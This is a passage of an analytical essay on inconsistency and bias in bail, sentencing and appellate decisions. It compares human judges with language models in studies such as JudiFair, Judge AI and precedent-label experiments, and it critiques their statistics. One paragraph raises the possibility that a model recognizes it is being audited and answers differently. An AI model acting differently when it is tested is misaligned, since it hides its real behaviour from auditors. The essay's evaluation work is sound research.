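Manchanda and colleagues therefore used a program that scores each tree on its errors and size, allows at most five questions in a row, and keeps every tree whose score is within 1% of the best. Statisticians call this collection a Rashomon set. The sets ranged from 7 trees for Judge 9 to 1,188 for Judge 1. When equally good trees use different facts, the decisions alone can't show which facts the magistrate relied on.

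Across the 21 magistrates, the best tree's accuracy ranged from 61% to 99%. Always predicting refusal of a personal bond would be right in 82.5% of cases across the whole dataset, and the best trees for 13 magistrates were less accurate than that. The comparison is rough because magistrates have different grant rates. It also slightly understates the trees' performance, because the researchers trained them to give grants and refusals equal weight overall. A tree that gets 75% of the grants and 75% of the refusals right is only 75% accurate, but it has learned something about who gets a personal bond, whereas always predicting refusal is more accurate without identifying any of those people.

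A magistrate whose decisions are easy to predict isn't necessarily judging well. The best decision trees for Judges 10 and 15 were right 99% and 98% of the time, but a magistrate who refused every personal bond would be perfectly predictable. Chen argues in *Using Machine Learning to Detect Human Rights Abuses* that differences in how predictable judges are can reveal indifference to the circumstances of a case.

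### Decisions that no good tree predicts

About 18% of the decisions did not fit any tree in the magistrate's set. The share ranged from 2% to 33% across magistrates. Manchanda and colleagues read the records of 100 such cases and found an explanation for every one. Some forms contained errors, such as ticks for both a personal and a secured bond. In other cases the magistrate knew something missing from the data, such as charges in another county or details of the alleged crime.

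Only the form errors are clearly noise, although the researchers use that word for all of this. In one pair of cases, both defendants were charged with the same class of family assault. One had allegedly threatened a woman and slammed a car door on her ankle, and he received a personal bond. The other, who did not receive one, had allegedly punched his wife repeatedly and hit their three-month-old child. The severity of an assault is legally relevant, and individual hearings exist so that magistrates can consider such facts.

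A judge can have a reason for an unusual decision and still decide badly. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) found in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* that 90% of the bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overrode its recommendations. Reading a sample of the Harris County cases that the trees predicted correctly would also help, since these may contain just as many unrecorded details.

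Manchanda and colleagues then removed the unexplained cases and trained one new tree per magistrate on the rest. For 17 of the 21 magistrates, the new tree matched at least 85% of the remaining decisions. Judge 4's figure rose from 66% to 92%. Removing the unexplained cases guaranteed part of this improvement. If a set contained only one tree, removing every case it got wrong would leave it with an accuracy of 100%, even if the magistrate had decided by tossing a coin. Larger sets reduce this effect but don't eliminate it. The accuracies from before the removal are much lower, but they are better evidence of how far the magistrates follow simple rules.

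### Is 55% agreement close to guessing?

To measure consistency, the researchers picked a case and found two similar ones, one decided by the same magistrate and one by another. They repeated this about 1,000 times for each pair of magistrates, giving extra weight to important facts such as age and type of offense. They report that similar cases had the same outcome 76% of the time when one magistrate decided both, but only about 55% of the time when different magistrates did, which they call close to random guessing.

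This depends on how many of the compared cases were grants. Two magistrates who each granted 17.5% of cases at random would agree more often than that:

0.825² + 0.175² = 0.71

The first term is the chance that both refuse, and the second is the chance that both grant. An agreement rate of 55% would be much worse than guessing, and it is also impossible here. Even if the two magistrates never granted the same case, they would disagree in at most 17.5% + 17.5% = 35% of cases, so they would agree in at least 65%.

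Grants must therefore have made up a larger share of the compared cases than of the whole dataset, at least 22.5% on average. The researchers may have balanced grants and refusals, as they did in other parts of the study, but they don't mention doing so here. Or each pair of magistrates may have contributed about the same number of comparisons, so that a magistrate with few cases and a high grant rate counted as much as one with thousands of cases and a low rate. If half of the compared cases were grants, guessing would produce 50% agreement, and if about a third were, it would produce about 55%. The description may well be right, but checking it requires the grant rate in the comparisons.

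The gap between 76% and 55% is stronger evidence that the choice of magistrate matters, because both figures come from the same cases, but it doesn't show that each magistrate follows a rule. Suppose one magistrate refuses everyone and another decides by coin toss. The first always agrees with himself and the second does so half the time, an average of 75%, and they agree with each other 50% of the time. These figures are close to the reported ones, even though the second magistrate has no rule. The 76% is also hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of their own chart, in which most magistrates agree with themselves 60% to 70% of the time and a few nearly 80%. Removing the unexplained cases probably raised these figures too, because it discarded decisions that departed from a magistrate's usual pattern.

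Different magistrates may also have heard different kinds of cases. When Manchanda and colleagues trained a program to predict the magistrate from the facts of a case, it was correct 12.7% of the time, compared with 4.8% by chance. Some magistrates, for instance, saw more defendants who were poor or wanted by immigration authorities. Random assignment would have balanced such differences, as it does in the best studies of refugee judges. Without it, the comparison between magistrates depends on matching cases by their recorded facts, which leave out how badly someone was hurt.

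In the study, the decision trees that predict the rulings of Judges 4 and 9 disagree in 94% of cases with defendants aged 24 or younger. The study compares predictions because the two magistrates didn't decide the same cases. The figure can help a reader choose which of their decisions to examine, but it doesn't show that the magistrates would really disagree so often.

I think the study makes it likely that a defendant's chance of a personal bond depends on the magistrate, but it doesn't establish by how much. Some disagreement is lawful where the rules leave room for discretion, but a magistrate couldn't justify refusing a bond because of which magistrate the defendant was assigned. France has outlawed using algorithms to predict or evaluate judges' behavior, according to *Early Career Citations Capture Judicial Idiosyncrasies and Predict Judgments* (2024), so such research isn't possible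 everywhere.

### One virtual judge for each region

If every judge decided the same case, their decisions could be compared without matching similar cases. Real judges rarely decide the same case, so *Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) replaces them with models. The paper opens with two thefts in different regions of China. Each thief took a phone worth 4,000 yuan, but one was sentenced to six months in prison and the other to nine.

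Their Legal Inconsistency Coefficient uses published Chinese criminal cases. The researchers divide the cases into K groups, for example by region, and train one model per group to predict the prison term from the facts. They then run all K models on the same test cases. For each case c, the disagreement is the standard deviation of the K predictions:

S(c) = √( (1/K) × Σ (Fᵢ(c) − F̄(c))² )

Fᵢ(c) is the prediction of group i's model, and F̄(c) is the average of all K predictions. The sum runs over the K models. Before this step, the researchers standardize each prediction by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation of the real sentences in the test group. The coefficient is the average of S(c) over all the test cases.

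Suppose two models predict sentences of six and nine months for the same theft, and real sentences have a standard deviation of six months. The standardized predictions are 0.5 apart, and each is 0.25 from their average, so S(c) is 0.25.

Wang and colleagues calculated the coefficient for seven regions and for male and female defendants. As a control, they also divided the cases of a single region into seven random groups:

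| Crime | Seven regions | One region, seven random groups | Men and women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 0.457 | 0.371 | 0.216 |
| Drug trafficking | 0.487 | 0.304 | 0.182 |
| Traffic offense | 0.553 | 0.127 | 0.251 |
| Theft | 0.376 | 0.262 | 0.220 |
| Picking quarrels and provoking trouble | 0.698 | 0.145 | 0.351 |

The random groups should have the same sentencing practices, but their models' predictions still differ because training is imperfect. The difference between the first two columns is therefore the best evidence of regional inconsistency. It is large for traffic offenses and provoking trouble, and modest for fraud. Even this difference could partly reflect regional differences in how courts describe the facts.

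Wang and colleagues conclude that gender inconsistency is much smaller than regional inconsistency. But the coefficient tends to rise with the number of groups, and they compared two genders with seven regions. In a simulation where every group had the same theft cases and sentences, the coefficient should have been zero, but it was 0.200 with two groups and 0.325 with seven. The real gender result for theft, 0.220, is hardly above the two-group baseline, so it provides little evidence of any gender difference. The regional result, 0.376, is not far above the seven-group baseline either.

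The researchers also found that courts seemed to sentence serious crimes more consistently. In the regional comparison, the amount of data could largely explain this. The three crimes with 500 cases per region scored between 0.54 and 0.87, while the two with 5,000 scored 0.27 and 0.38. The pattern was weaker but still present in the comparison between men and women, where most crimes had 5,000 cases per group.

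### What a model learns from judges who disagree

A model can reproduce the disagreement in its labels if it has some clue to who made each decision. Suppose Judge A grants a personal bond to every young defendant with a clean record, and Judge B refuses all of them. A model given the judge's name can match every label and score perfectly on an accuracy-based audit, while giving opposite answers for two identical defendants who appear before different judges. Both defendants could object that the judge's name is not a legally relevant fact. The objection is especially strong for the Chinese sentences, because criminal judgments are supposed to be uniform across the country, as Wang and colleagues note.

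Without such clues, the most accurate model can follow a rule that no magistrate has ever applied. Suppose three magistrates each look at one fact. The first grants a personal bond to anyone over 30, the second to anyone with no earlier warrants, and the third to anyone with a job. They hear equal numbers of cases, spread evenly over the eight possible combinations of these facts. If the data don't identify the magistrate, the most accurate rule is to grant a personal bond to anyone who meets at least two of the three conditions. That rule matches 75% of the past decisions, whereas each magistrate's own rule matches only 67%, so the audit would score it higher.

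A model can average prison terms directly. Wang and colleagues trained their models to minimize the squared difference between the logarithms of the real and predicted terms. If half of a set of identical thefts led to six months in prison and half to nine, the best prediction by this measure would be about 7.3 months, a term no court imposed.

Their attempts to reduce regional disagreement show how accuracy can conflict with consistency. One method trained the part of the model that reads the facts to hide which region a case came from. For theft, this reduced the coefficient from 0.376 to 0.128 but raised the average error from 6.7 to 7.4 months. The researchers explain that sentences differ between regions, so a model that ignores the region fits them less well. Another method trained a shared reading component on all the regions. It reduced the coefficient to 0.056 and the error to 5.2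 months, partly because the model learned from more data. But separately trained models scored 0.325 even when their sentences were identical, so much of the drop to 0.056 must come from sharing a component and doesn't measure how much regional bias the method removed.

A compromise treats like cases alike, which is better than letting the outcome depend on which magistrate a defendant gets. If six and nine months are both lawful sentences for the theft, 7.3 months probably is too. But if the nine-month sentences rest on a misreading of the statute, the compromise carries part of that mistake into every sentence. In Harris County, a compromise would also leave the magistrate without the reasons that the rules require. The judges could openly adopt the two-out-of-three rule as a policy, which defendants could then challenge. Even then, a magistrate who wanted to set unaffordable bail would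 have to explain why nothing less would be enough for the person at the hearing.

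## Language models sentencing altered Chinese criminal cases

The Harris County magistrates never ruled on the same defendant, so researchers could only compare cases that looked similar on paper. A language model can decide the same case many times, so researchers can run a counterfactual test, in which they change one fact, keep the rest, and check whether the decision changes. If a model sentences a thief to 12 months when the file lists him as a worker and 15 months when it lists him as a farmer, the crime can't explain the gap because it is the same in both versions.

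### How JudiFair works

In *LLMs on Trial*, Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) built JudiFair, a large set of such tests, from 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. They listed 65 characteristics that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values in total. Creating one version of each judgment for each value gives 177,100 cases. Some characteristics describe the defendant, victim, defense lawyer, prosecutor or judge, such as their sex, religion or savings. Others describe the crime, such as the season when it happened, or the procedure, such as whether the court broadcast the trial online.

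Each version contains a sentence such as "Defendant is female." The instructions tell the model to ignore its identity as an AI and act as a judge who knows Chinese law. It must output the crime, the verdict, the type of punishment and the number of months in prison, with no explanation. JudiFair therefore tests outcomes and can't show what rationale a model would have given.

The 16 models came out between January 2024 and January 2025. They were Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash and Flash 8B, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, Microsoft's Phi 4, Amazon's Nova Lite and Nova Micro, Liquid AI's LFM 7B and LFM 40B, Mistral's Nemo and Small 3, Alibaba's Qwen2.5 7B and 72B, Zhipu's GLM 4 and GLM 4 Flash, and DeepSeek's V3 and a small version of R1. The main results cover 15 of them at a temperature of 0, the lowest setting for randomness in a model's choice of words. Hu and colleagues ran the other, DeepSeek V3, only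 at a temperature of 1.

### Three measures of unfairness

*Inconsistency* is the share of judgments in which a model's answer changes when a characteristic changes, averaged over the characteristics. A change from 60 months to 61 counts as much as a change from 60 to 120.

*Bias* means that the changes lean in one direction. Hu and colleagues estimate it with a regression:

ln(sentence + 1) = case + effect of the value + error

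The "case" term gives each judgment its own starting level, so the regression compares a judgment only with altered copies of itself. The regression uses the logarithm of sentence length, so an effect of 0.05 means a sentence about 5% longer. The main regression covers only fixed-length prison terms, so it would not detect the effect of a characteristic that changed a 15-year term to a life sentence.

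*Imbalanced inaccuracy* means that a model's predictions are further from the real sentences for one group than for another. Hu and colleagues distinguish this from bias using the example of a model that predicts 100 months for men and 200 for women when the real sentence was 150 months for both. The error is 50 months for each sex, so an audit that compared errors would not reveal that the model predicts sentences twice as long for women.

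The average error can also differ between groups when the average prediction is the same. Suppose the real sentences in two cases are both 100 months. A model predicts 100 months for both when the defendants are workers, but 50 and 150 when they are farmers. The average prediction is 100 months for both occupations, but the average absolute error is 0 for workers and 50 months for farmers.

A model's errors on an altered case are hard to interpret because the court sentenced only the original defendant, and nobody knows what sentence it would have given if one fact had been different.

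Imbalanced inaccuracy also overlaps with bias in practice. The models' average error was 219% of the real sentence, and an error above 100% is possible only when the prediction is too long. If a model is too harsh on both versions of a case, the version with the longer predicted sentence also has the larger error. This may be why models with more biases also tended to have more imbalances.

### What the models did

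Hu and colleagues report the average inconsistency as over 15% in one place and around 18% in another, but the 15 figures in their table average 20.6%. The average is 18.2% without the DeepSeek model and 15.0% without DeepSeek or LFM 40B, so the reported averages may come from earlier stages of the study. Those two models changed their answers in 55% and 59% of judgments, respectively, and the others in between 7.5% and 21.6%.

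The researchers found significant bias in 14 of the 15 models. They made 96 comparisons per model and counted an effect as significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 10% of the time, so about ten of the 96 should look significant by chance. The 14 models had between 19 and 39 characteristics with a significant effect, and the remaining model, LFM 40B, had 12.

Statistically significant effects can be small. GLM 4 gave sentences about 7% longer when a high court heard the case instead of a primary court. GLM 4 Flash gave defendants with no savings sentences 11% shorter than defendants with a million yuan, a difference of almost seven months on a five-year term.

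Hu and colleagues say the models' biases tend to resemble those of human judges, for example in treating women more leniently. Their detailed results don't support this well. Of the first five models they list, GLM 4 and Qwen2.5 72B gave women 3% to 4% shorter sentences, but GLM 4 Flash, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave women 6% to 11% longer sentences.

All of these effects are small compared with the models' errors. The predicted sentence differed from the real one by 65 months on average, ranging from 46 months for the best model to 111 for the worst, although the instructions set a maximum of 180 months for a single crime. All of the models were far too inaccurate to sentence people, even without the biases.

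### Noise can hide bias

Models with higher inconsistency had fewer statistically significant biases. Hu and colleagues suggest that randomness obscures the biases, and a simple calculation supports this explanation. Suppose a model's sentences are three months longer on average when the case is heard in a higher court, and a researcher compares 1,000 pairs of cases. If the difference within a pair typically varies by 10 months for other reasons, the uncertainty in the average is 10/√1000, or about 0.3 months, and the effect is obvious. If it varies by 100 months, the uncertainty is about three months, and the same effect could easily be due to chance.

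The best evidence comes from running the same model at both temperatures:

| Model | Inconsistency at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 | Biased characteristics at temperature 0 | At temperature 1 | Average error at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 | 17% | 77% | 39 | 12 | 48 months |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 13% | 28% | 30 | 20 | 56 months |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 14% | 60% | 30 | 12 | 62 months |
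| DeepSeek R1 (32B) | 55% | 74% | 22 | 13 | 46 months |
| LFM 40B | 59% | 79% | 12 | 13 | 111 months |

Phi 4 lost more than two thirds of its detectable biases at the higher temperature, but it probably hadn't become fairer, since its answers now changed in three quarters of the judgments. An auditor who only counted biases at temperature 0 would choose LFM 40B, which had the largest errors and the most inconsistent answers.

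More accurate models had more statistically significant biases. Hu and colleagues think a model that learns to imitate real judges also learns their prejudices. They may be right, but noise in a model's predictions could produce the same pattern, because it increases the model's errors and makes its biases harder to detect.

Both correlations depend heavily on LFM 40B. Across all 15 models, the number of biased characteristics has a correlation of −0.62 with inconsistency and −0.70 with average error. Without LFM 40B, these shrink to −0.34 and −0.42, and neither is statistically significant. The DeepSeek model doesn't fit the link between accuracy and bias, since it had the smallest average error but fewer biased characteristics than most models.

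### Asking the same question twice

A model may give different answers to the same case. Before the main experiment, Hu and colleagues repeated some trial queries three times to check their instructions, but they don't report how often the answers differed. Without that figure, readers can't tell how much of the 20.6% comes from the altered facts.

It could be a large part. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) took 500 American federal appeals in which one of the judges had dissented. They used a model to summarize the facts and each side's best arguments and to change the names. They then asked three models 20 times per question which side should win, at a temperature of 0. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers to 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o to 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 to 50.4%.

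These questions were deliberately hard, and a single differing answer among the 20 was enough for a question to count as unstable. If 19 answers favor one side and one favors the other, two answers picked at random will differ only 10% of the time. A legal expert who read pairs of opposite answers found no unsound analysis, because the model had just weighed the arguments differently. A losing party could still object that the result was luck. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme mention a Virginia judge who lost his post after deciding a custody dispute by tossing a coin.

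More recent models can be more consistent, at least on other kinds of question. *Same Scores, Different Decisions* (2026) tested ten systems, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5, on 17 statements about each of 30 contracts. Repeating the same request changed between 0% and 6.5% of the systems' judgments, and reordering the statements changed between 1.6% and 16.3%. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) asked one model to list the legal issues in 50 court judgments twice. The two lists matched with an F1 score of 78%, compared with 88% for the lists of two human experts. Manchanda and colleagues compared similar bail cases and found that human judges can be inconsistent too.

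Repeating each question and taking a majority vote reduces the noise, but not a bias that affects every run. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, asked two older OpenAI models 50 times which of two AI-written answers was better. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts went against the model's own majority. It took 11 votes for the majority to match the 50-vote result 95% of the time.

### How an effect can hide in a flip rate

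Medical researchers have worked out how to read a counterfactual test when a model is noisy. Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, call the rate at which a model disagrees with itself on an unchanged case its instability floor. In six models making clinical decisions, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. For a yes-or-no decision on one case, they show that

expected flip rate = average floor of the two versions + δ²

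The flip rate is how often the decision differs between the two versions, and δ is the difference in the chance of a "yes".

Suppose a model sentences a man to prison in 80% of runs and a woman with an otherwise identical file in 90%. Two runs on the man's file give different answers 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time, and two runs on the woman's file do so 18% of the time, for an average floor of 25%. One run on each file gives different answers 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 26% of the time. This flip rate is only one percentage point above the floor, even though the woman is ten points more likely to go to prison.

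The effect is much easier to see when the flips are separated by direction. In 1,000 such pairs of files, only the woman would go to prison in about 180 and only the man in about 80. JudiFair tests for bias by looking for this kind of imbalance, so the lack of a repeat control weakens that test much less than it weakens the inconsistency figure. The test can still miss effects that cancel out. If a model gave women longer sentences for assault and shorter ones for theft, the average difference could be zero.

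### Who decides that a fact is irrelevant?

Legal experts drew up JudiFair's list of characteristics and removed cases where a listed characteristic matters in law. For example, they left out bribery and other crimes by officials when they changed a defendant's occupation. They tested age only on defendants between 18 and 75, because Chinese law has special rules for people outside that range. A list for refugee claims would need many more exceptions, including religion and ethnicity.

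The level of the court was among the characteristics that most often affected sentences, but its effect is harder to interpret. Hu and colleagues note that higher courts usually hear more serious or complex cases. A model that forecasts sentences should use this information, but a judge already has the details of the crime and can't add months because a higher court is hearing the case. The effect is therefore a fault in a model that acts as a judge, but it differs from prejudice against a group of people.

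### Edited files and overlapping characteristics

Real judgments don't report the presiding judge's savings or sexual orientation, and a model may give such details more weight because they are unusual. Some edits also contradict the rest of the file. When Hu and colleagues changed the season of a crime, they added an instruction that the new season overrides any other date in the text.

A model might recognize that it is being tested. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), a study of models' decisions about applicants, tries to avoid this by varying the applicants' other qualities along with their race, in a balanced pattern, so that no single request looks like an audit. It also varies irrelevant details, such as a hobby, to see how strongly a model reacts to them.

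In JudiFair, GLM 4 Flash gave sentences 2.7% shorter when the crime took place at 3 p.m. instead of 9 a.m., and 2.2% longer when the defendant was bisexual instead of heterosexual. Nobody would attribute the time-of-day difference to prejudice. The effect of sexual orientation may be just as arbitrary a reaction to the wording, although a defendant who got a longer sentence because of it would still have good reason to complain. Bellibatlu and colleagues point out that changing a description tests how a model responds to those words, which may differ from how it would treat a real person whose whole file reflects that characteristic.

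The 65 characteristics also overlap. GLM 4 gave sentences about 5% shorter when the defendant, the victim or the defense lawyer had no savings. This looks like one reaction to a mention of poverty, but it counts as three biases. Hu and colleagues compare each model's total with what chance would produce if all 96 comparisons were independent. On that assumption, 20 or more false alarms would occur about 0.1% of the time. If the comparisons came in 24 groups of four that always gave the same result, that many would occur about 9% of the time. This weakens the evidence of bias in a model like Mistral Small 3, with 19 biased characteristics, but Phi 4's 39 would be very unlikely to arise by chance under either assumption.

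### Newer models and changes that should matter

*LLMs on Trial* found no sign that the newer models in its sample were fairer, but even those are now almost two years old. No one appears to have published a rerun of JudiFair on models released in 2026. In a related experiment, *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (Wu, 2026) had 20 frontier models act as jurors in American criminal cases. Wu kept the crime the same and varied the defendant's background and courtroom statement. Emotional statements could backfire, and the political ideology Wu assigned to a juror strongly affected how severe the verdict was.

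A model that sentenced every defendant to 36 months would pass all three of JudiFair's measures. In *Which Changes Matter?*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) therefore also change facts that should affect the result under Chinese criminal law, such as whether the defendant acted in self-defense or meant to cause harm. A model that answered these cases at random would score well if they only counted how often its answer changed, so they also check whether it picks the correct statute.

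Chen and colleagues found that existing models often reacted to irrelevant changes and confused similar crimes. They propose LexGuard, which uses GPT-5.2 to extract the facts and suggest statutes from both the prosecution's and the defense's perspectives. A separate logic program then checks whether the facts satisfy each statute's conditions. Chen and colleagues report that LexGuard reduced the influence of irrelevant characteristics. However, the logic program can only check the facts it receives, so if the language model describes the same act as deliberate for one defendant and careless for another, the program will not detect the unequal treatment.

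## Federal judges and GPT models given the same cases

Eric Posner and Shivam Saran of the University of Chicago Law School also tested whether models respond to both legally relevant and legally irrelevant facts, using two cases that other researchers had already given to US federal judges.

### A war crimes appeal

The first was a simulated appeal based on a real case from the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, designed four versions by varying whether precedent supported or opposed the lower court's decision and whether the defendant was sympathetic or unsympathetic. Each judge decided only one version.

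The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but the rates at which they upheld the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant's characteristics, which were legally irrelevant. The judges' written reasons discussed precedent and policy but not the defendant's characteristics.

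Spamann and Klöhn (2024), in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making?*, compared the judges with students from elite law schools and got opposite results. Posner and Saran (2025), in *Judge AI*, then gave the appeal to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that newer ones have since overtaken:

| | Did precedent affect decisions? | Did sympathy affect decisions? |
|---|---|---|
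| 31 federal judges | Not detectably | Strongly |
| 91 law students | Strongly | No |
| GPT-4o | Strongly | No |

Posner and Saran tried various instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the judges, but none worked. They call GPT-4o a *formalist*, meaning a judge who applies only the legal rules. Legal *realists* think that judges also respond to fairness, sympathy and likely consequences.

GPT-4o would score better than the judges on a metric that compared outcomes for the two defendants, but a judge who upheld every decision without reading the file would score just as well.

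The results for the judges are quite uncertain. With about 15 judges per defendant, a gap of 45 percentage points has a margin of error of about 30 points. The margin for the effect of precedent is similar, so the experiment would usually have missed a real effect of 20 points. Spamann and Klöhn also describe the precedent as weak, and a court may have good reason to give it little weight. GPT-4o's strong reaction to the precedent is therefore not necessarily better legal reasoning.

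Posner and Saran suggest that GPT's resemblance to students counts against it. They argue, in a passage quoted by the bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton, that GPT must be a worse judge than the professionals unless students are better judges too. This inference is weak because experienced judges may be better at most of the job, such as running a trial or assessing witnesses, and still be worse at setting aside their feelings about a defendant.

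### A car accident and two ways to choose the law

Posner and Saran's follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, uses a more ordinary case, in which a passenger is injured while getting a ride from a friend. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, had given the same case to 61 federal judges, who had 50 minutes and realistic materials. The accident happened in Kansas or Nebraska, but the court was in Wyoming or South Dakota. The judge had to choose between Kansas and Nebraska law, which could determine whether the passenger's damages were capped.

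Wyoming makes this choice by a *rule*, which attaches a fixed result to a definite fact. Its courts apply the law of the place where the accident happened. South Dakota uses a *standard*, which states a general test and leaves the judge to decide what it requires in each case. Its courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute, considering where the injury and the careless driving took place, where the parties live and where their relationship is centered. In the carer's allowance example, an income limit of $20,000 is a rule, and a law that excluded anyone with "adequate means" would be a standard.

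The two approaches give opposite answers when the friends live in one state and have the accident in the other:

| Court | Accident in Kansas, both live in Nebraska | Accident in Nebraska, both live in Kansas |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (rule) | Kansas law | Nebraska law |
| South Dakota (standard) | Nebraska law | Kansas law |

According to *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?*, on the law blog Lawtee, GPT-5 reached the legally correct result every time, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Google's Gemini 3 Pro also made no errors, though some other models did.

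Judges who were right half the time need not have been guessing. A judge who always applied the law of the place of the accident would be right in every Wyoming case and wrong in every South Dakota case, for an average of 50%. A judge who always chose the law that gave the passenger more money would also average 50%. There is some evidence of both habits. In *Law Matters Less Than We Thought*, Spamann and Klerman (2023) report that judges who should have used the standard tended to follow the place of the accident, and that judges somewhat favored the plaintiff under both approaches. The paper's 2021 version also reports that many judges awarded full compensation even when the law seemed to require a cap.

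This experiment also varied whether the plaintiff or the defendant was more sympathetic, and found no effect on the judges. The strong effect of sympathy in the war crimes appeal may therefore depend on the kind of case, or the small sample may have exaggerated it.

Posner and Saran count any departure from the law as an error, but in a passage that a Hacker News reader quotes, they warn that departures "may not always reflect true lawlessness." Under a standard, a judge may be using the discretion it gives. This could excuse a South Dakota judge who gave the place of the accident a lot of weight, but it is much harder to excuse a Wyoming judge who ignored the rule. The 52% figure combines both kinds of departure. The judges followed the law more often under the rule than under the standard, but the difference was not statistically significant.

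GPT-5's perfect score doesn't prove that it weighed the factors in the standard. It could have got every South Dakota case right by always choosing the law of the state where both friends lived. To tell the difference, a researcher would need cases where the friends live in different states, for example with the driver in Kansas, the passenger in Nebraska and most of their friendship taking place in one of the two.

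### Following the law or doing justice

In both of Posner and Saran's experiments, the models had a legal question to answer. Katz and Zamir's *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined cases where applying the legal rule may be unjust. It compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and they disregarded the legal rules when told to decide by what was just. The human participants balanced the two.

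Suppose two applicants for the carer's allowance earn too much to qualify. One earns $20,001, just over the limit, because her employer paid her December wages late, and the other earns $35,000 but has high expenses. An official who balances law and justice might make an exception only for the first. A model instructed to follow only the law would refuse both, and one instructed to consider only hardship might pay both, so whoever writes the instructions decides both cases without seeing either file.

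Requiring the models to give reasons hardly changed their decisions. They became somewhat less formalist when asked to consider sympathy for the parties or to predict a judge's decision instead of making their own, but they remained far more formalist than people in both cases. The prediction result suggests that the models have some information about how judges depart from rules but don't use it when they act as the judge.

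Katz found a similar difference in contract disputes. According to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*, people sometimes gave up their rights or shared a loss when the other party faced real hardship. GPT-4o almost never shared a loss and treated strict enforcement as both legally and morally right.

Other models don't all behave this way. *Experimenting on the psychology of LLMs* (Roth, 2026) reproduces the abstract of a study by Christoph Engel, Yoan Hermstrüwer and Alison Kim that used moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. OpenAI's o3-mini followed an instruction to decide on deontological grounds, which treat some acts as wrong whatever their consequences, and did not weigh those grounds against the number of lives saved. GPT-4 decided by the number of lives saved and essentially ignored the instruction, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 came closest to the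 human participants. These dilemmas aren't court cases, but they show that a result for one model may not hold for another.

### Does following a precedent mean reasoning from it?

GPT-4o decided the war crimes appeal differently when the precedent changed. A judge who reasons from precedent would do that, but so would a model that copied the outcome of whatever case it saw. The a fortiori constraint may help distinguish the two, because a precedent binds only cases that are at least as strong for the side that won the precedent.

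Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how past cases influence models' decisions by changing the cases' facts and recorded decisions separately. Models decided requests for refunds and similar claims under written policies, with three past cases to consult. All the requests were close calls for the main model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

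In one example, a customer of the online game store Steam wanted a refund because an update had removed a cooperative mode that the store had advertised. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played for three hours. The policy guaranteed refunds only for less than two hours of play and left other requests to the store's discretion. The records described three past customers with the same complaint but weaker claims, including one who had waited 200 days and played for 120 hours. When the records showed that the store had refused all three, DeepSeek never approved the new request in six tries. When the researchers changed the three recorded decisions to approvals, it approved the request all six times.

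A lawyer might do the same, arguing that if the store gave a refund after 120 hours of play, it should give one after three hours. But another of the three customers had a ban for cheating, which removes the right to a refund under the policy. Approving that customer's refund was plainly a mistake, and the model's instructions were to apply the written policy.

Across 65 requests under nine policies based on real ones, changing the recorded decisions from refusals to approvals raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42 percentage points. On policies the researchers invented, the same change raised the rates for GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 by about 31 points each.

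The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the records showed no decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often after seeing past cases that deserved approval than after seeing ones that deserved refusal. This is harder to defend as legal reasoning, because a case without an outcome can't be a precedent. Yao and colleagues suggest that a request may look weaker next to strong ones. If the effect came from DeepSeek correcting mistakes, it should have appeared mainly in requests that people would refuse. It was 23 points for those and 25 points for requests that people would approve, although the sample was too small to rule out a sizable difference.

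Another result looks more like legal reasoning, in which less similar cases should count for less. Changing the decisions in past cases moved DeepSeek's approval rate by 43 points when those cases closely resembled the request, but by only 9 points when they closely resembled a different request under the same policy. The facts alone still had an effect of 22 points.

Refund desks have no hierarchy of courts, so we can't use these figures to estimate how strongly a model would react to a real precedent. But they show that a change in the outcome is weak evidence of reasoning. A better version of the war crimes experiment would keep the precedent's outcome and change its facts until it no longer applied. A model that reasons from precedent should then stop following it.

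Katz and Zamir found that adding precedents had little effect on the models they tested, including GPT-4o. This may be because the scenarios they used already contained a rule that the models could apply, whereas precedent was the main legal variable in the war crimes appeal.

### Is steady rule-following what law wants?

The first argument for formalism is predictability. If the place of the accident determines the law, a driver's insurer can find out which law applies before anyone goes to court. Legislators who choose a rule accept occasional bad results in exchange for certainty, and a judge who departs from the rule overturns that choice.

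Formalism also protects equal treatment. In the war crimes appeal, a defendant's chances with the human judges depended heavily on a legally irrelevant description. The judges didn't mention it in their reasons, so a defendant who lost would not have known to challenge it. According to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner objects to AI judges partly because their stated reasons may not be what produced the decision. The same objection applies to these federal judges.

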